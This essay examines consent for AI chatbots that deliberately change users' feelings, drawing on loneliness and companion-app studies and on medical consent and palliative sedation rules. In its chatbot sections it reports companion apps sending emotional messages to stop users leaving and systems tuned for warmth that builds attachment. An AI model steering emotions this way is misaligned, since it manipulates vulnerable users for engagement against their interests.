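# When an AI system may deliberately change a user's emotional state

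## Changing feelings on purpose, and what consent requires

Chatbots affect how people feel. General assistants such as ChatGPT mostly do this as a side effect, while companion apps (chatbot products sold for friendship, romance or emotional support) exist largely to do it. A change of mood also changes what a person notices, wants and decides, so it matters who intended the change and whether the person agreed to it. Doctors have long faced a similar question. They sedate dying patients, treat people in psychiatric crises according to instructions those people wrote while well, and implant stimulators that adjust mood. The consent rules developed for such practices are a starting point for AI systems, although some don't fit them well.

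A woman might write to a chatbot at one in the morning that her sister has not spoken to her since their mother's funeral, and that she can't stop crying. The reply could inform her with a few facts about grief and family quarrels, soothe her, distract her by asking about the film she mentioned yesterday, or provoke her by remarking that the sister sounds cruel. Any of these replies, including the factual one, would probably change how she feels.

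These replies differ in purpose. A deliberate alteration is an act or design meant to change how someone feels, while a side effect on mood comes from something done for another reason. A rough test is whether the reply could succeed without changing her mood: the factual reply may, but the soothing one can't. Side effects can still be severe. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user reports a panic attack after waking up to find the site down, though presumably nobody designed the outage to frighten anyone.

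The purpose is harder to identify with a chatbot than with a friend, because no person writes each reply. We can look for it in the operator's instructions, the training objective and the user's own request. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between systems that infer or optimise over emotional states and systems that merely influence them, and calls either kind unsafe if it causes harm in normal use. It also describes a case in between. Developers train models on human ratings of single replies, and because raters reward warmth and agreement, the models become warm and agreeable, even if nobody set out to change users' moods. But a developer who knows about this effect and keeps it because users come back for it is changing their moods on purpose.

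The user and the operator (the company that runs the system) can also want the same message to do different things. The woman wants to sleep, and the operator may want that for her or may want another twenty minutes of conversation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness assistant that claims to serve the user's health while also optimising for engagement, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) documents apps that send emotional messages just as the user tries to leave. If she agrees to let the system help her sleep, she has not agreed to let it keep her talking, even if it would use the same words for both.

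### How a reply changes a mood

There are roughly six routes, and a real reply usually combines several of them.

| Route | Example, for the woman at one in the morning |
| --- | --- |
| Tone and mirroring | A short, quiet answer to a short, quiet message, slightly calmer than hers |
| Attention and validation | "Of course her silence hurts, so soon after the funeral." |
| Reappraisal | "Could she be avoiding the grief, and not you?" |
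| Distraction | "Tell me five things you can see from where you're sitting." |
| Choice of topic | "What did your mother like to cook?" |
| Timing | Comfort in the first line, or only once she has told the whole story |

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people talk to a chatbot about emotional topics and 193 others write journal entries on the same topics, then asked everyone how happy they felt. The chatbot group was happier on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was widest on the bleak ones. The chatbot's tone followed the user's but was more positive in 90% of cases. Users moved towards that tone on negative topics, and became slightly less positive on positive ones. The first messages in the two groups were similar in length and tone, so the difference in happiness probably came from what the chatbot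 wrote. But the researchers describe its prompt as one for facilitating dialogue, so the change in mood looks more like a side effect than a treatment. They took the ratings right after each conversation, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

Mirroring a user's emotion does not necessarily make the user feel better. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) compared users' messages with companion chatbots' immediate replies and found that the replies matched the user's dominant emotion far more often than chance, and sometimes amplified it. The finding covers the chatbots' text, not users' moods, but an angry user who gets an even angrier reply has little reason to calm down.

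Attention can also change how people feel. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after a language model's replies (a mean rating of 5.43) than after replies from human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39). They also felt better able to cope. Validation in the strict sense covers only the feeling. Under the scoring rubric in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a reply scores well if it treats someone's frustration as understandable while staying neutral on the facts and on who was right. By that standard, an assistant validates the woman's feelings by telling her that her hurt makes sense, and goes beyond validation if it adds that her sister was cruel.

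Reappraisal means helping someone see an event differently so that it feels different. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) defines distraction as redirecting attention away from the distressing thought, which leaves the person's interpretation unchanged. The difference matters for consent because a reappraisal gives the woman a claim she can examine and reject, such as that her sister may be grieving too, while distraction and tone give her no claim to evaluate.

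Asking someone to write about a topic can change their mood. Heffner's journal writers had no chatbot, yet they reported the highest happiness after writing about gratitude and the lowest after writing about hurt feelings. As for timing, *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) treats deciding when to validate as a separate task from deciding what to say, because language models tend to validate too early and too often. Heffner and colleagues also found that participants tended to be happier afterwards when their last message was more positive relative to their first. Messages in the middle had a weaker and statistically uncertain effect. If that holds elsewhere, the end of a conversation is a sensitive time to intervene.

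All six routes also create a feedback loop, in which the user's mood shapes the reply and the reply shapes the user's mood when writing the next message. Ifländer and colleagues argue that the resulting harm can build up over weeks even if a reviewer wouldn't flag any single reply.

### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid when the person giving it has capacity, knows what will be done and is not under pressure. It also has a defined scope, and the person can withdraw it. *Decision making and consent*, in effect since 2020 and issued by the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, sets out what each element involves in practice.

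Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. Someone who cannot do one of these things lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* add that someone can lack capacity for one matter and have it for another, and that capacity can fluctuate.

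Capacity is judged for a particular decision at a particular time because some decisions involve more to weigh than others, and a person's ability to weigh it can change from hour to hour. The woman can almost certainly decide whether to talk about something else for a while, since there is little to understand and a mistake would waste only a few minutes. Deciding whether to let an app steer her mood every evening for the next year is much harder, and one in the morning is a bad time to do it. But crying does not mean she lacks capacity. The GMC tells doctors to presume that every adult has capacity, and not to infer a lack of it from a choice that looks unwise.

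Unlike a knee operation, changing someone's mood affects the judgment they use to evaluate the change. A user whom a chatbot has calmed may be content to have been calmed. Ifländer and colleagues worry that, over longer periods, a system can reshape a person's emotional responses while they still feel like her own. Approval afterwards is therefore weaker evidence than permission beforehand.

The GMC expects doctors to explain what an option involves, its purpose and risks, and the alternative of doing nothing, and to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. For a chatbot, that would mean telling users that they are talking to software meant to change how they feel, and what the operator gains from it. According to *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), most people feel significantly less heard and supported once they learn that an empathic message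 came from an AI. By medical standards, that is not normally a reason to stay silent, because a doctor may withhold information a patient needs only in very exceptional cases of serious harm, and the patient's becoming upset or refusing treatment does not qualify. Disclosure doesn't solve every problem, though. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feeling Machines* that people who know they are talking to a machine still become deeply attached to it.

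Freedom from pressure is a matter of degree. The GMC accepts that many things influence a patient, but draws the line at influence so strong that the patient can't exercise free will. The rule on scope is stricter. Outside an emergency, a doctor must not go beyond what the patient agreed to. By that standard, a user who asks a chatbot to cheer them up has not agreed to let it prolong the conversation. Patients can also change their minds at any time, and doctors should review a decision with them when much time has passed or any aspect of the treatment has changed. Replacing the model behind a chatbot would seem to be such a change.

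### Who gives permission, and when

If the woman asks for a distraction, she consents at the time. If she sets the app to slow the conversation down whenever her messages turn panicky, and can switch the setting off at any time, she has given standing consent, which is permission given once for a series of later interventions. Consent in advance also covers later interventions, but she gives it while well, for a time when she may lack capacity and be unable to judge whether the arrangement still suits her. Some of these arrangements ask others to override her if she later refuses.

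When a person lacks capacity and has left no binding instruction, English law requires anyone who decides for her to act in her best interests. The *Explanatory Notes* describe this as an objective test, in which her past and present wishes count alongside other factors, and not as a guess at what she would have chosen. Nobody may decide for an adult who has capacity, so an operator may not do so even when the operator is sure she would feel better.

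The remaining cases involve no consent, but some are defensible. In an emergency, for example, the GMC lets doctors give immediately necessary treatment to a patient who lacks capacity and whose wishes they can't discover, provided they choose the least restrictive option and explain the treatment once the patient recovers. Covert influence, which nobody discloses and the person is unlikely to notice, has no similarly obvious justification.

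Operators will often point to their terms of service as evidence of consent. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to all 86 generative AI tools they studied, and the overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change them at any time. Their study is about copyright and disputes, not mood, but the weakness applies more generally. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, invited 500 people aged 50 and over to join a fictitious social network. 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4% accepted terms that required a kidney or another "redundant organ" as payment. They spent 81 seconds on average on a text that takes at least 16 minutes to read. The participants were a paid survey panel and may have clicked more carelessly than they would in real life.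 But in an earlier study cited in the paper, which tracked more than 48,000 real users of software providers' sites, fewer than 0.2% opened the terms.

US courts treat such terms as contracts, which is a separate matter from consent. A click is poor evidence that the user understood anything about how the system might affect her mood, and terms that the provider can rewrite do not set limits on what she agreed to. In medicine, the GMC likewise holds that a completed consent form does not replace a conversation. A click still has some value, because someone who downloads an app advertised as a comforting friend has some idea of what she is getting, although that idea comes from the advertisement rather than the terms.

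### The objection that all conversation changes mood

Requiring consent to change someone's feelings can sound absurd, because every conversation changes feelings. A shopkeeper's "good morning" does it, and a person who asked permission before each kind word would be exhausting. A chatbot can't avoid the problem by staying neutral, since a flat reply to a crying woman also changes her mood, probably for the worse.

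The objection is right about single kind words, and medicine treats small things in much the same way. The GMC lets doctors rely on non-verbal consent for quick, barely invasive steps such as an examination. Even then, the doctor should explain what is about to happen and why, stop at once if the patient says no, and watch for signs of confusion or unhappiness. The *Explanatory Notes* take a similar approach to decisions for people who lack capacity. Carers need not consult anyone about minor decisions such as whether to watch television, but they must when a series of them adds up to a significant one. That rule fits chatbots fairly well. A chatbot needs no permission for one warm sentence, but it does for a thousand selected because they keep a lonely person talking.

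For the cases in between, Gabriel and colleagues suggest looking at the influencer's intent, how visible the influence is, the balance of power, who gains, and what the relationship leads people to expect. They note that people generally accept advertising from a company to its customers, but that it isn't clear people would accept similar influence from an assistant that acts as a friend or therapist. These factors don't set a sharp threshold, and there probably isn't one.

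### What medicine can and cannot supply

Medicine is a useful comparison because its practitioners deliberately alter mood and consciousness in patients who are frightened, confused or unable to answer, and have had to write rules for when they may do so. But those rules depend on safeguards that a chatbot lacks. Doctors are licensed, and the GMC requires them to be satisfied that they have consent or other valid authority before they treat anyone. They also owe the patient a duty of care, so a doctor who concludes that a requested treatment would not serve the patient's needs should not provide it, however much the patient wants it. A company that sells comfort by subscription has no equivalent professional duty to turn a customer away.

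A diagnosis also gives a doctor a reason to intervene and some way of telling when to stop. Nothing in the woman's message shows that she is ill. Her sadness looks like a fitting response to the facts, and no diagnosis determines how much of it a chatbot should relieve.

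## Chatbots that people ask for comfort

An adult who opens a chatbot to feel better has consented to a change of mood about as clearly as anyone could. She chose the purpose herself, can tell fairly quickly whether the chatbot is helping, and can close the app. But she may not have agreed to the effects the comfort has on her over the following months. Trial results are encouraging for the first evening but much less so for those later months.

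### Therapy chatbots

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can relieve distress in people who are ill comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports on 210 adults, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, who had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day, and they could also start a conversation at any time.

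Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average from their own starting point, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). People on waiting lists often improve a little too, so these percentages overstate the chatbot's effect. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users still improved more than people on the waiting list on all three conditions. However, comparison with a waiting list can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of daily attention and expecting to be helped.

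Therabot's developers trained it on material they had written from established psychotherapy practice, and during the trial researchers stood ready to step in if a participant mentioned suicide or the software answered badly. They warn that such systems can become dangerous to someone in a crisis if no clinician oversees them. The participants had consented to a supervised treatment with a stated purpose and an end date. They said they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Someone who tells a general assistant the same things may trust it just as much but has none of these safeguards.

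A larger trial tested something milder on people who were mostly well. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave a wellbeing app called Flourish to about half of 486 American students for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. By the end, positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations higher in the app group (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people), and loneliness had fallen slightly faster. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. The app regularly encourages users to connect with other people, for instance by suggesting that they compliment someone, and the researchers suspect that this helped reduce loneliness. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

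### Relief on the day

Most people who seek comfort from a chatbot don't use a clinical product. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that are closer to ordinary use of a companion app. In one, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI called Jessie or a human stranger, watching YouTube, or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with Jessie and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. YouTube made no significant difference, and the people who did nothing ended up lonelier. The groups were small (54 people knowingly talked to the AI), and the researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension check, but the results held when those people were included.

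They then had 314 people talk to a newer version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations. It also fell gradually over the week, but it fell at least as fast among 362 people who only filled in a daily questionnaire. The sessions therefore seem to have relieved loneliness each day without a cumulative effect.

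*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a two-week study. The researchers had 296 first-term university students text a supportive chatbot called Sam every day, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a brief journal entry. Students' bad moods eased right after they texted either partner, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. But by the end, only the students with a human partner were less lonely than when they started. Those who texted Sam were as lonely as the journal writers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cautions that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

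### What happens over weeks and months

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They varied whether people typed or spoke, how expressive the voice was and what the conversations were about. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly. But every participant used the chatbot, so we can't know from this study what would have happened without it.

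People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. The association was largest for dependence (a coefficient of 0.10, against 0.03 for loneliness). The researchers didn't assign how long people talked, though, and some may have talked for longer because they were already becoming lonelier. They did assign the topics, and people given personal topics finished slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could talk about anything. Both differences were too small to support much of a conclusion.

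*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effects of warmth by controlling how warm a chatbot is. The researchers worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They trained a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some trait. Here the trait was relationship-seeking, which meant joking, claiming to have feelings, sharing confidences and showing an interest in the user's life. Adding the vector while the model runs makes its replies warmer by a set amount, and subtracting it makes them cooler. The researchers built five versions of an open model, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

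| Outcome | Warm models compared with cool ones | Over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the model seemed | 11 points higher in the first session (out of 100) | 4 points higher by the twentieth |
| Mood right after a conversation | 2.5 points better on average | The lift faded |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher on average | It grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher at the end | Compared with answers before the trial |
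| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | No difference | Measured before and after |
| Social health (loneliness, connectedness) | No significant difference | Measured before and after |

As the weeks passed, people enjoyed the warm models less, felt less understood, and minded parting from them more. Kirk and colleagues describe this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. When they tracked individuals, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, one more person would follow this pattern than if they had discussed politics with a cool one. The pattern was identified from four weeks of questionnaires and is not a diagnosis. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, not far above that of the typical model released in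 2025.

In a parallel experiment, 1,506 other people had only one conversation, and a month later its warmth had made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship. So agreeing to one comforting conversation is different from agreeing to a month of them. Over the month, warmth had no measurable health benefit, and people assigned emotional topics finished with marginally worse emotional health than people assigned political ones (0.06 standard deviations). Compared with the single-conversation group, the people who talked about politics had improved and the people who talked about their feelings had not changed. The emotional conversations therefore seem to have failed to help rather than done harm, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments.

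*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a French trial in which one group of adults was asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group rated their conversations as enjoyable. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that such conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which leaves people less inclined to go out or call someone. The AI group talked every day because a researcher had asked them to, whether or not they needed comforting, so someone who turns to a chatbot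 only after a bad day might fare better.

Taking AI away has also reduced loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 ChatGPT users' access to AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week break lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day break, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after people could use AI again. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result is limited evidence about people who seek comfort from chatbots. But loneliness fell without a significant change in emotional state, so a user who judges a chatbot by how she feels after each chat could easily miss its effect on her loneliness.

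The longer studies are surveys, which can't establish causation. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were, by then, using chatbots more for companionship and confiding in them more. Sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing, and less time spent with people in person accounted for most of the association. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. People who used chatbots more went on to report more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found only the reverse pattern, in which people who felt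 less connected went on to use chatbots more.

A chatbot can probably make a lonely person feel better for an evening, but talking to it every evening does not reliably make her less lonely, and she becomes more attached to it. Whether she ends up worse off is less certain, and probably depends on how she uses it and who else is in her life. Most of the experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at comforting people and at keeping them coming back.

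### Whether tonight's consent covers the months

Suppose the woman who wrote about her sister finds the conversation helpful and comes back most nights until spring. By then she looks forward to it all day and would be upset to lose it. She agreed to be calmed down, but nobody asked her whether she wanted to become this attached to the conversations.

Doctors would treat a user's attachment to a comfort chatbot as a known risk of the treatment. A doctor who prescribes sleeping pills warns the patient about dependence, and a patient who takes them after the warning has accepted that risk, though agreeing to two weeks of pills is not agreeing to two years. By that standard, if an operator knows that users grow attached and doesn't tell the user, she has consented only to the comfort. The operator needs separate permission to tune the model to make her attached so that she keeps paying.

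Many people will find this fussy. Adults choose comforts with far worse records, such as drinking, watching television until two in the morning, or going back to friends who are bad for them, and nobody asks them to confirm those choices every month. The average effects in the British trial were a few points on a hundred-point scale. Attachment may also be what the user came for, and people normally miss what they have grown fond of. Kirk and colleagues themselves point out that novelty wears off in good human relationships too, while attachment deepens. For a housebound man of eighty, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be the radio. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger, whom Osmonbekov quotes, doesn't think a chatbot can replace the richness of human relationships, but she says the relief it gives is "not nothing". If a company kept asking this man whether he was sure, it would be treating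 him as less competent because he is lonely.

The argument for asking again is that the arrangement helps to produce her wish to continue, which we would normally take as a sign that it suits her. If she has come to want the conversations more while enjoying them less, her return each night is poor evidence that she is getting what she came for. The comfort may also dull a loneliness that would otherwise have pushed her to ring a friend. If a treatment changes what the patient wants, that seems at least as good a reason to revisit consent as the GMC's own reasons, which are the passage of time and a change of treatment.

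This argument has two weak points. Friends, churches and universities also change what people want, and we don't usually think the new wants are any less theirs. And when the user is asked to renew her consent, she is already attached, so she will probably agree. If attachment makes her nightly return unreliable as evidence, it makes her renewed consent unreliable too.

The second problem has partial solutions. The app could ask her in the first week what she wants from it, keep her answer, and show it to her when it asks again. She would then compare her life with her own earlier aim, not the operator's idea of a good life. If she replies that she started because she couldn't sleep and now simply likes the company, the operator should accept that. The app could also suggest a week off. When Zhao and colleagues cut people off from AI, some reported asking friends, relatives or colleagues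 things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot, and that sort of change is hard to notice while the chatbot is still there.

The first problem has no real answer, but it matters less if renewal is limited in scope. An adult with capacity may keep using a chatbot that does her no good, and nobody should lock her out for failing to fill in a form. Without renewed consent, she could lose only the features that deepen the bond, such as messages claiming that the chatbot has missed her, and would still get ordinary, polite replies. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025), which draws on a survey of 344 Character.AI users, recommends "dynamic consent scaffolding" along with prompts that encourage users to reflect. A month seems a reasonable interval because most of these effects had appeared by then in the British trial, though the data don't point to exactly a month. A marked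 change in use, say from drafting emails to confiding every night, would be a reason to ask sooner.

### A short consent exchange, and what it costs

At one in the morning the exchange has to be brief. The woman has just written that she can't stop crying. The chatbot could begin with a sentence that responds to her, such as "That silence must hurt, so soon after the funeral", and then make an offer:

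"I can try to help you feel calmer, or we can just talk about what happened. Chats like this often help for an evening, but they don't reliably make people less lonely over time, and some people get attached to them. You can type 'plain' whenever you want me to stop trying to change how you feel."

If she answers "calmer, please", she has consented to being calmed for tonight. The chatbot may then slow the pace, suggest a distraction or offer a kinder reading of her sister's silence. When she says she is going to sleep, it should say good night and nothing more. If she ignores the offer and keeps talking about her sister, it should respond with ordinary kindness, without trying to steer her emotions. If she types "plain", it should drop the soothing techniques and stay polite, without asking why. If she mentions wanting to die, it should set the offer aside and turn to crisis help.

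An operator would most like to move the sentence about attachment to the sign-up screen, where hardly anyone would read it. But the chatbot doesn't need to repeat it every night. It could include it the first time she asks for comfort and again a month later, at the start of an afternoon chat, when she is better able to think about it. The later message might read: "When you started, you wanted help getting to sleep. Is that still why you come here? I can carry on like this, be plainer, or stay quiet for a week. The company earns more if you carry on."

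All this makes the chatbot somewhat less warm, and much of the comfort comes from its warmth. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,381 people spend 15 minutes with Jessie, with a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, or with a bot that could only handle grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the bot. Average scores for feeling heard were 71, 25 and 12, respectively. A consent message that reads like a leaflet could therefore spoil the comfort it asks permission to give. But the assistant in that experiment was cold for the full 15 minutes, whereas this offer takes up part of one message and opens with sympathy. Comfort also doesn't seem to depend on forgetting that Jessie is a machine. In the earlier experiment, loneliness fell by 0.25 standard deviations among people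 who knew it was, and by 0.30 among those who believed Jessie was human.

The loss of flow is harder to justify. A crying woman who wanted a reply gets a choice and a warning, and some people in her position will close the app, including some it would have helped. Fewer might leave if the message came after their second or third message. Nobody seems to have tested a message like this one, so we can only guess how many would leave. It is easier to estimate what users lose by choosing plainer replies later. In the British trial, people came to like the warm models less and the cool ones more, and the difference in appeal shrank by about 60%. A user who types "plain" after a month would probably give up much less than she would have on the first night.

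## Palliative sedation as relief of last resort

In palliative sedation, doctors give a patient with a life-limiting disease drugs meant to reduce consciousness, because nothing else relieves the suffering well enough. Unlike a user whom a chatbot has calmed, a patient under deep sedation isn't awake and can't object. Few deliberate changes to how a person feels go further, so the consent rules are strict and unusually detailed. The main European rules are in *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024).

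Surges and colleagues estimate that sedation precedes 10–18% of deaths among palliative care patients in Europe, but the figure is rough. *Review of European guidelines on palliative sedation* (Surges, 2022) gives the same range for all deaths in Europe, which would mean far more people, and *Palliative sedation at the end of life* (Barry, Brodrick and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from 12% to 67%. The figures probably vary partly because "sedation" can mean anything from an hour's drowsiness to unconsciousness until death.

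### From the first conversation to waking the patient

If a man is dying of lung cancer and getting steadily more breathless, under the European framework his doctors should raise the possibility of sedation before he needs it and plan with him for emergencies such as massive bleeding. They should record his wishes where everyone caring for him can find them. Several experts consulted on the framework disliked raising the subject early in an illness. Surges and colleagues reply that recent studies show patients and families benefit from planning ahead.

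When his breathlessness gets out of control, a doctor with enough experience of palliative care assesses him urgently, with colleagues from other professions if possible. They have to establish that his suffering is refractory. According to a summary by the EAPC, the professionals judge whether it is untreatable, meaning that no other method is likely to bring enough relief in an acceptable time and without unacceptable side effects, and the patient judges whether it is intolerable. His doctors therefore can't sedate him if he finds the breathlessness bearable, and he can't insist on sedation if another drug would probably help by the evening. If he is too ill to take part, his legal representative or the people close to him take his place.

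The 2009 version of the framework was vaguer. Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010), in *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation*, complained that it didn't make clear what counted as refractory or how that related to intolerable suffering. The revision sets out who decides what, but the decision still depends on judgement because, as Barry and colleagues note, there is no standard tool for assessing refractory symptoms.

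Except in an unforeseen emergency, the doctors must then explain the aims, methods, benefits and risks of sedation and get his informed consent. If he lacks capacity, they consider any advance directive and any preferences he has expressed, or ask those close to him what he would have wanted. If there is no document and no representative, they give comfort measures, which can include sedation, in his best interests. Whether to give him fluids is a separate decision.

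A doctor and a nurse start the sedation together, normally with a light dose. They check the patient at least every 20 minutes until he is adequately sedated, and after that at least three times a day if the sedation is continuous. They sedate him more deeply only if light sedation has failed or clearly won't work in time, or in an emergency such as suffocation. Except in end-of-life emergencies, they should plan to interrupt the sedation where possible to reassess the situation with him. Under the framework, staff stop midazolam, the usual drug, 30 minutes before they expect him to wake if it is given into a vein, and two hours before if it is given under the skin.

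### Who agreed on these rules

The framework consists of 42 statements, which the researchers settled by the Delphi method, in which experts rate statements separately, the organisers revise the statements in light of the comments, and the experts rate them again. The researchers first split the 2009 framework into 38 statements and asked 31 experts what needed changing. They then put 42 revised statements to a larger panel, of whom 66 answered the first round and 59 the second. A statement needed at least 80% agreement to pass.

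Four statements did not pass the first round. One listed the situations that call for sedation, and the other three dealt with trying light sedation first, using it intermittently, and using it for distress that is mainly psychological or existential. After rewriting, all 42 statements passed, but the one on psychological and existential distress had the lowest final score, at 83%. Its earlier draft called for an initial 24 to 48 hours of sedation, while the final text leaves the period to be agreed with each patient.

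A Delphi panel can show what experts agree on, but not whether they are right. Surges and colleagues say that clinical trials are still lacking, which is a serious gap in the advice on drugs. It matters less for the rules on consent, because no trial could settle what a dying person is entitled to decide. However, of the 59 people in the second round, 38 were doctors and one was a psychologist or psychotherapist, and a panel with more patients might have settled some things differently.

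### Depth, timing and how much to tell

Proportionality means using the weakest and shortest intervention that gives enough relief. The European framework applies this to both the depth and the timing of sedation. Staff adjust the drug to the lowest dose that relieves the suffering, and keep the patient able to interact as far as possible. Earlier in an illness, sedation for limited periods usually suits a patient better than continuous sedation. It can relieve suffering until another treatment takes effect (transient sedation) or give the patient a break from a situation that has worn them out (respite sedation). By this definition, deeply sedating someone for moderate symptoms is not palliative sedation.

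The 2009 framework described sedation as a last resort. The corresponding statement in the revision instead calls for careful consideration, because the patient will probably lose the ability to interact. Sedation still comes late, since the suffering has to be refractory, but the revision also tells staff not to withhold sedation injudiciously, which can wrong the patient too.

Another addition is that the doctor should adapt the discussion "to the extent that the patient wishes to be informed". A commentary published by the EAPC lists this among the few substantive changes. The man with lung cancer may want to know that he will be asleep and that his wife can stay, but not how people suffocate. This is compatible with consent because he sets the limit himself. It would be different if his doctor decided that he was better off not knowing. He presumably can't decline all information, since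 he has to know that the drugs will make him less conscious in order to agree to them.

### Whether despair is a reason to sedate

Existential suffering is distress about one's existence, such as dread of death, isolation, loss of control or a sense that life has no meaning. *Survival Outcomes in Palliative Sedation Based on Referring Versus On-Call Physician Prescription* cites studies in which 10–14% of patients experienced it. The most disputed question in this area is whether doctors may sedate someone for existential suffering.

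The European framework allows sedation for existential distress, with extra precautions. It gives three reasons for treating such distress differently from pain. Its severity can change quickly and people may adapt to it, so it is harder to show that the distress is refractory. Other treatments have few side effects, so trying them carries less risk. And a patient can be in despair while still far from death. Experts in palliative care must therefore assess the psychological, social and spiritual sides of the suffering, calling in other specialists if necessary, and try intermittent sedation first. The revised Swiss recommendations, *Palliative sedation*, also accept that existential distress can be refractory.

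The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a narrower view. Its ethics opinion, published with background reports as AMA's *5.6 Sedation to Unconsciousness in End-of-Life Care* (2022), permits sedation to unconsciousness only in the final stages of terminal illness and only for refractory clinical symptoms. It excludes existential suffering, which calls for "appropriate social, psychological or spiritual support". In a 2008 report, the AMA's ethics council explains that other kinds of help address the causes of this suffering better, and gives the example of a lonely patient, who needs company that sedation doesn't provide.

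The two bodies disagree less than they seem to. The AMA opinion covers only sedation to unconsciousness, which is expected to last until death, according to the 2008 report. The European framework also covers light sedation and sedation for a night's respite. The 2008 report allows that severe psychological distress may justify sedation to unconsciousness once doctors have ruled out treatable mental illness. They still disagree about the rare patient whose dread has persisted through counselling, visits from a chaplain, medication and several periods of respite, because the European framework might allow doctors to sedate her to unconsciousness and the AMA opinion would not.

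If doctors may sedate a breathless man because he suffers intolerably and nothing else helps, the same reason seems to apply to a woman who suffers as much from dread. Other kinds of help usually address the causes of despair better, but we are assuming she has already had them.

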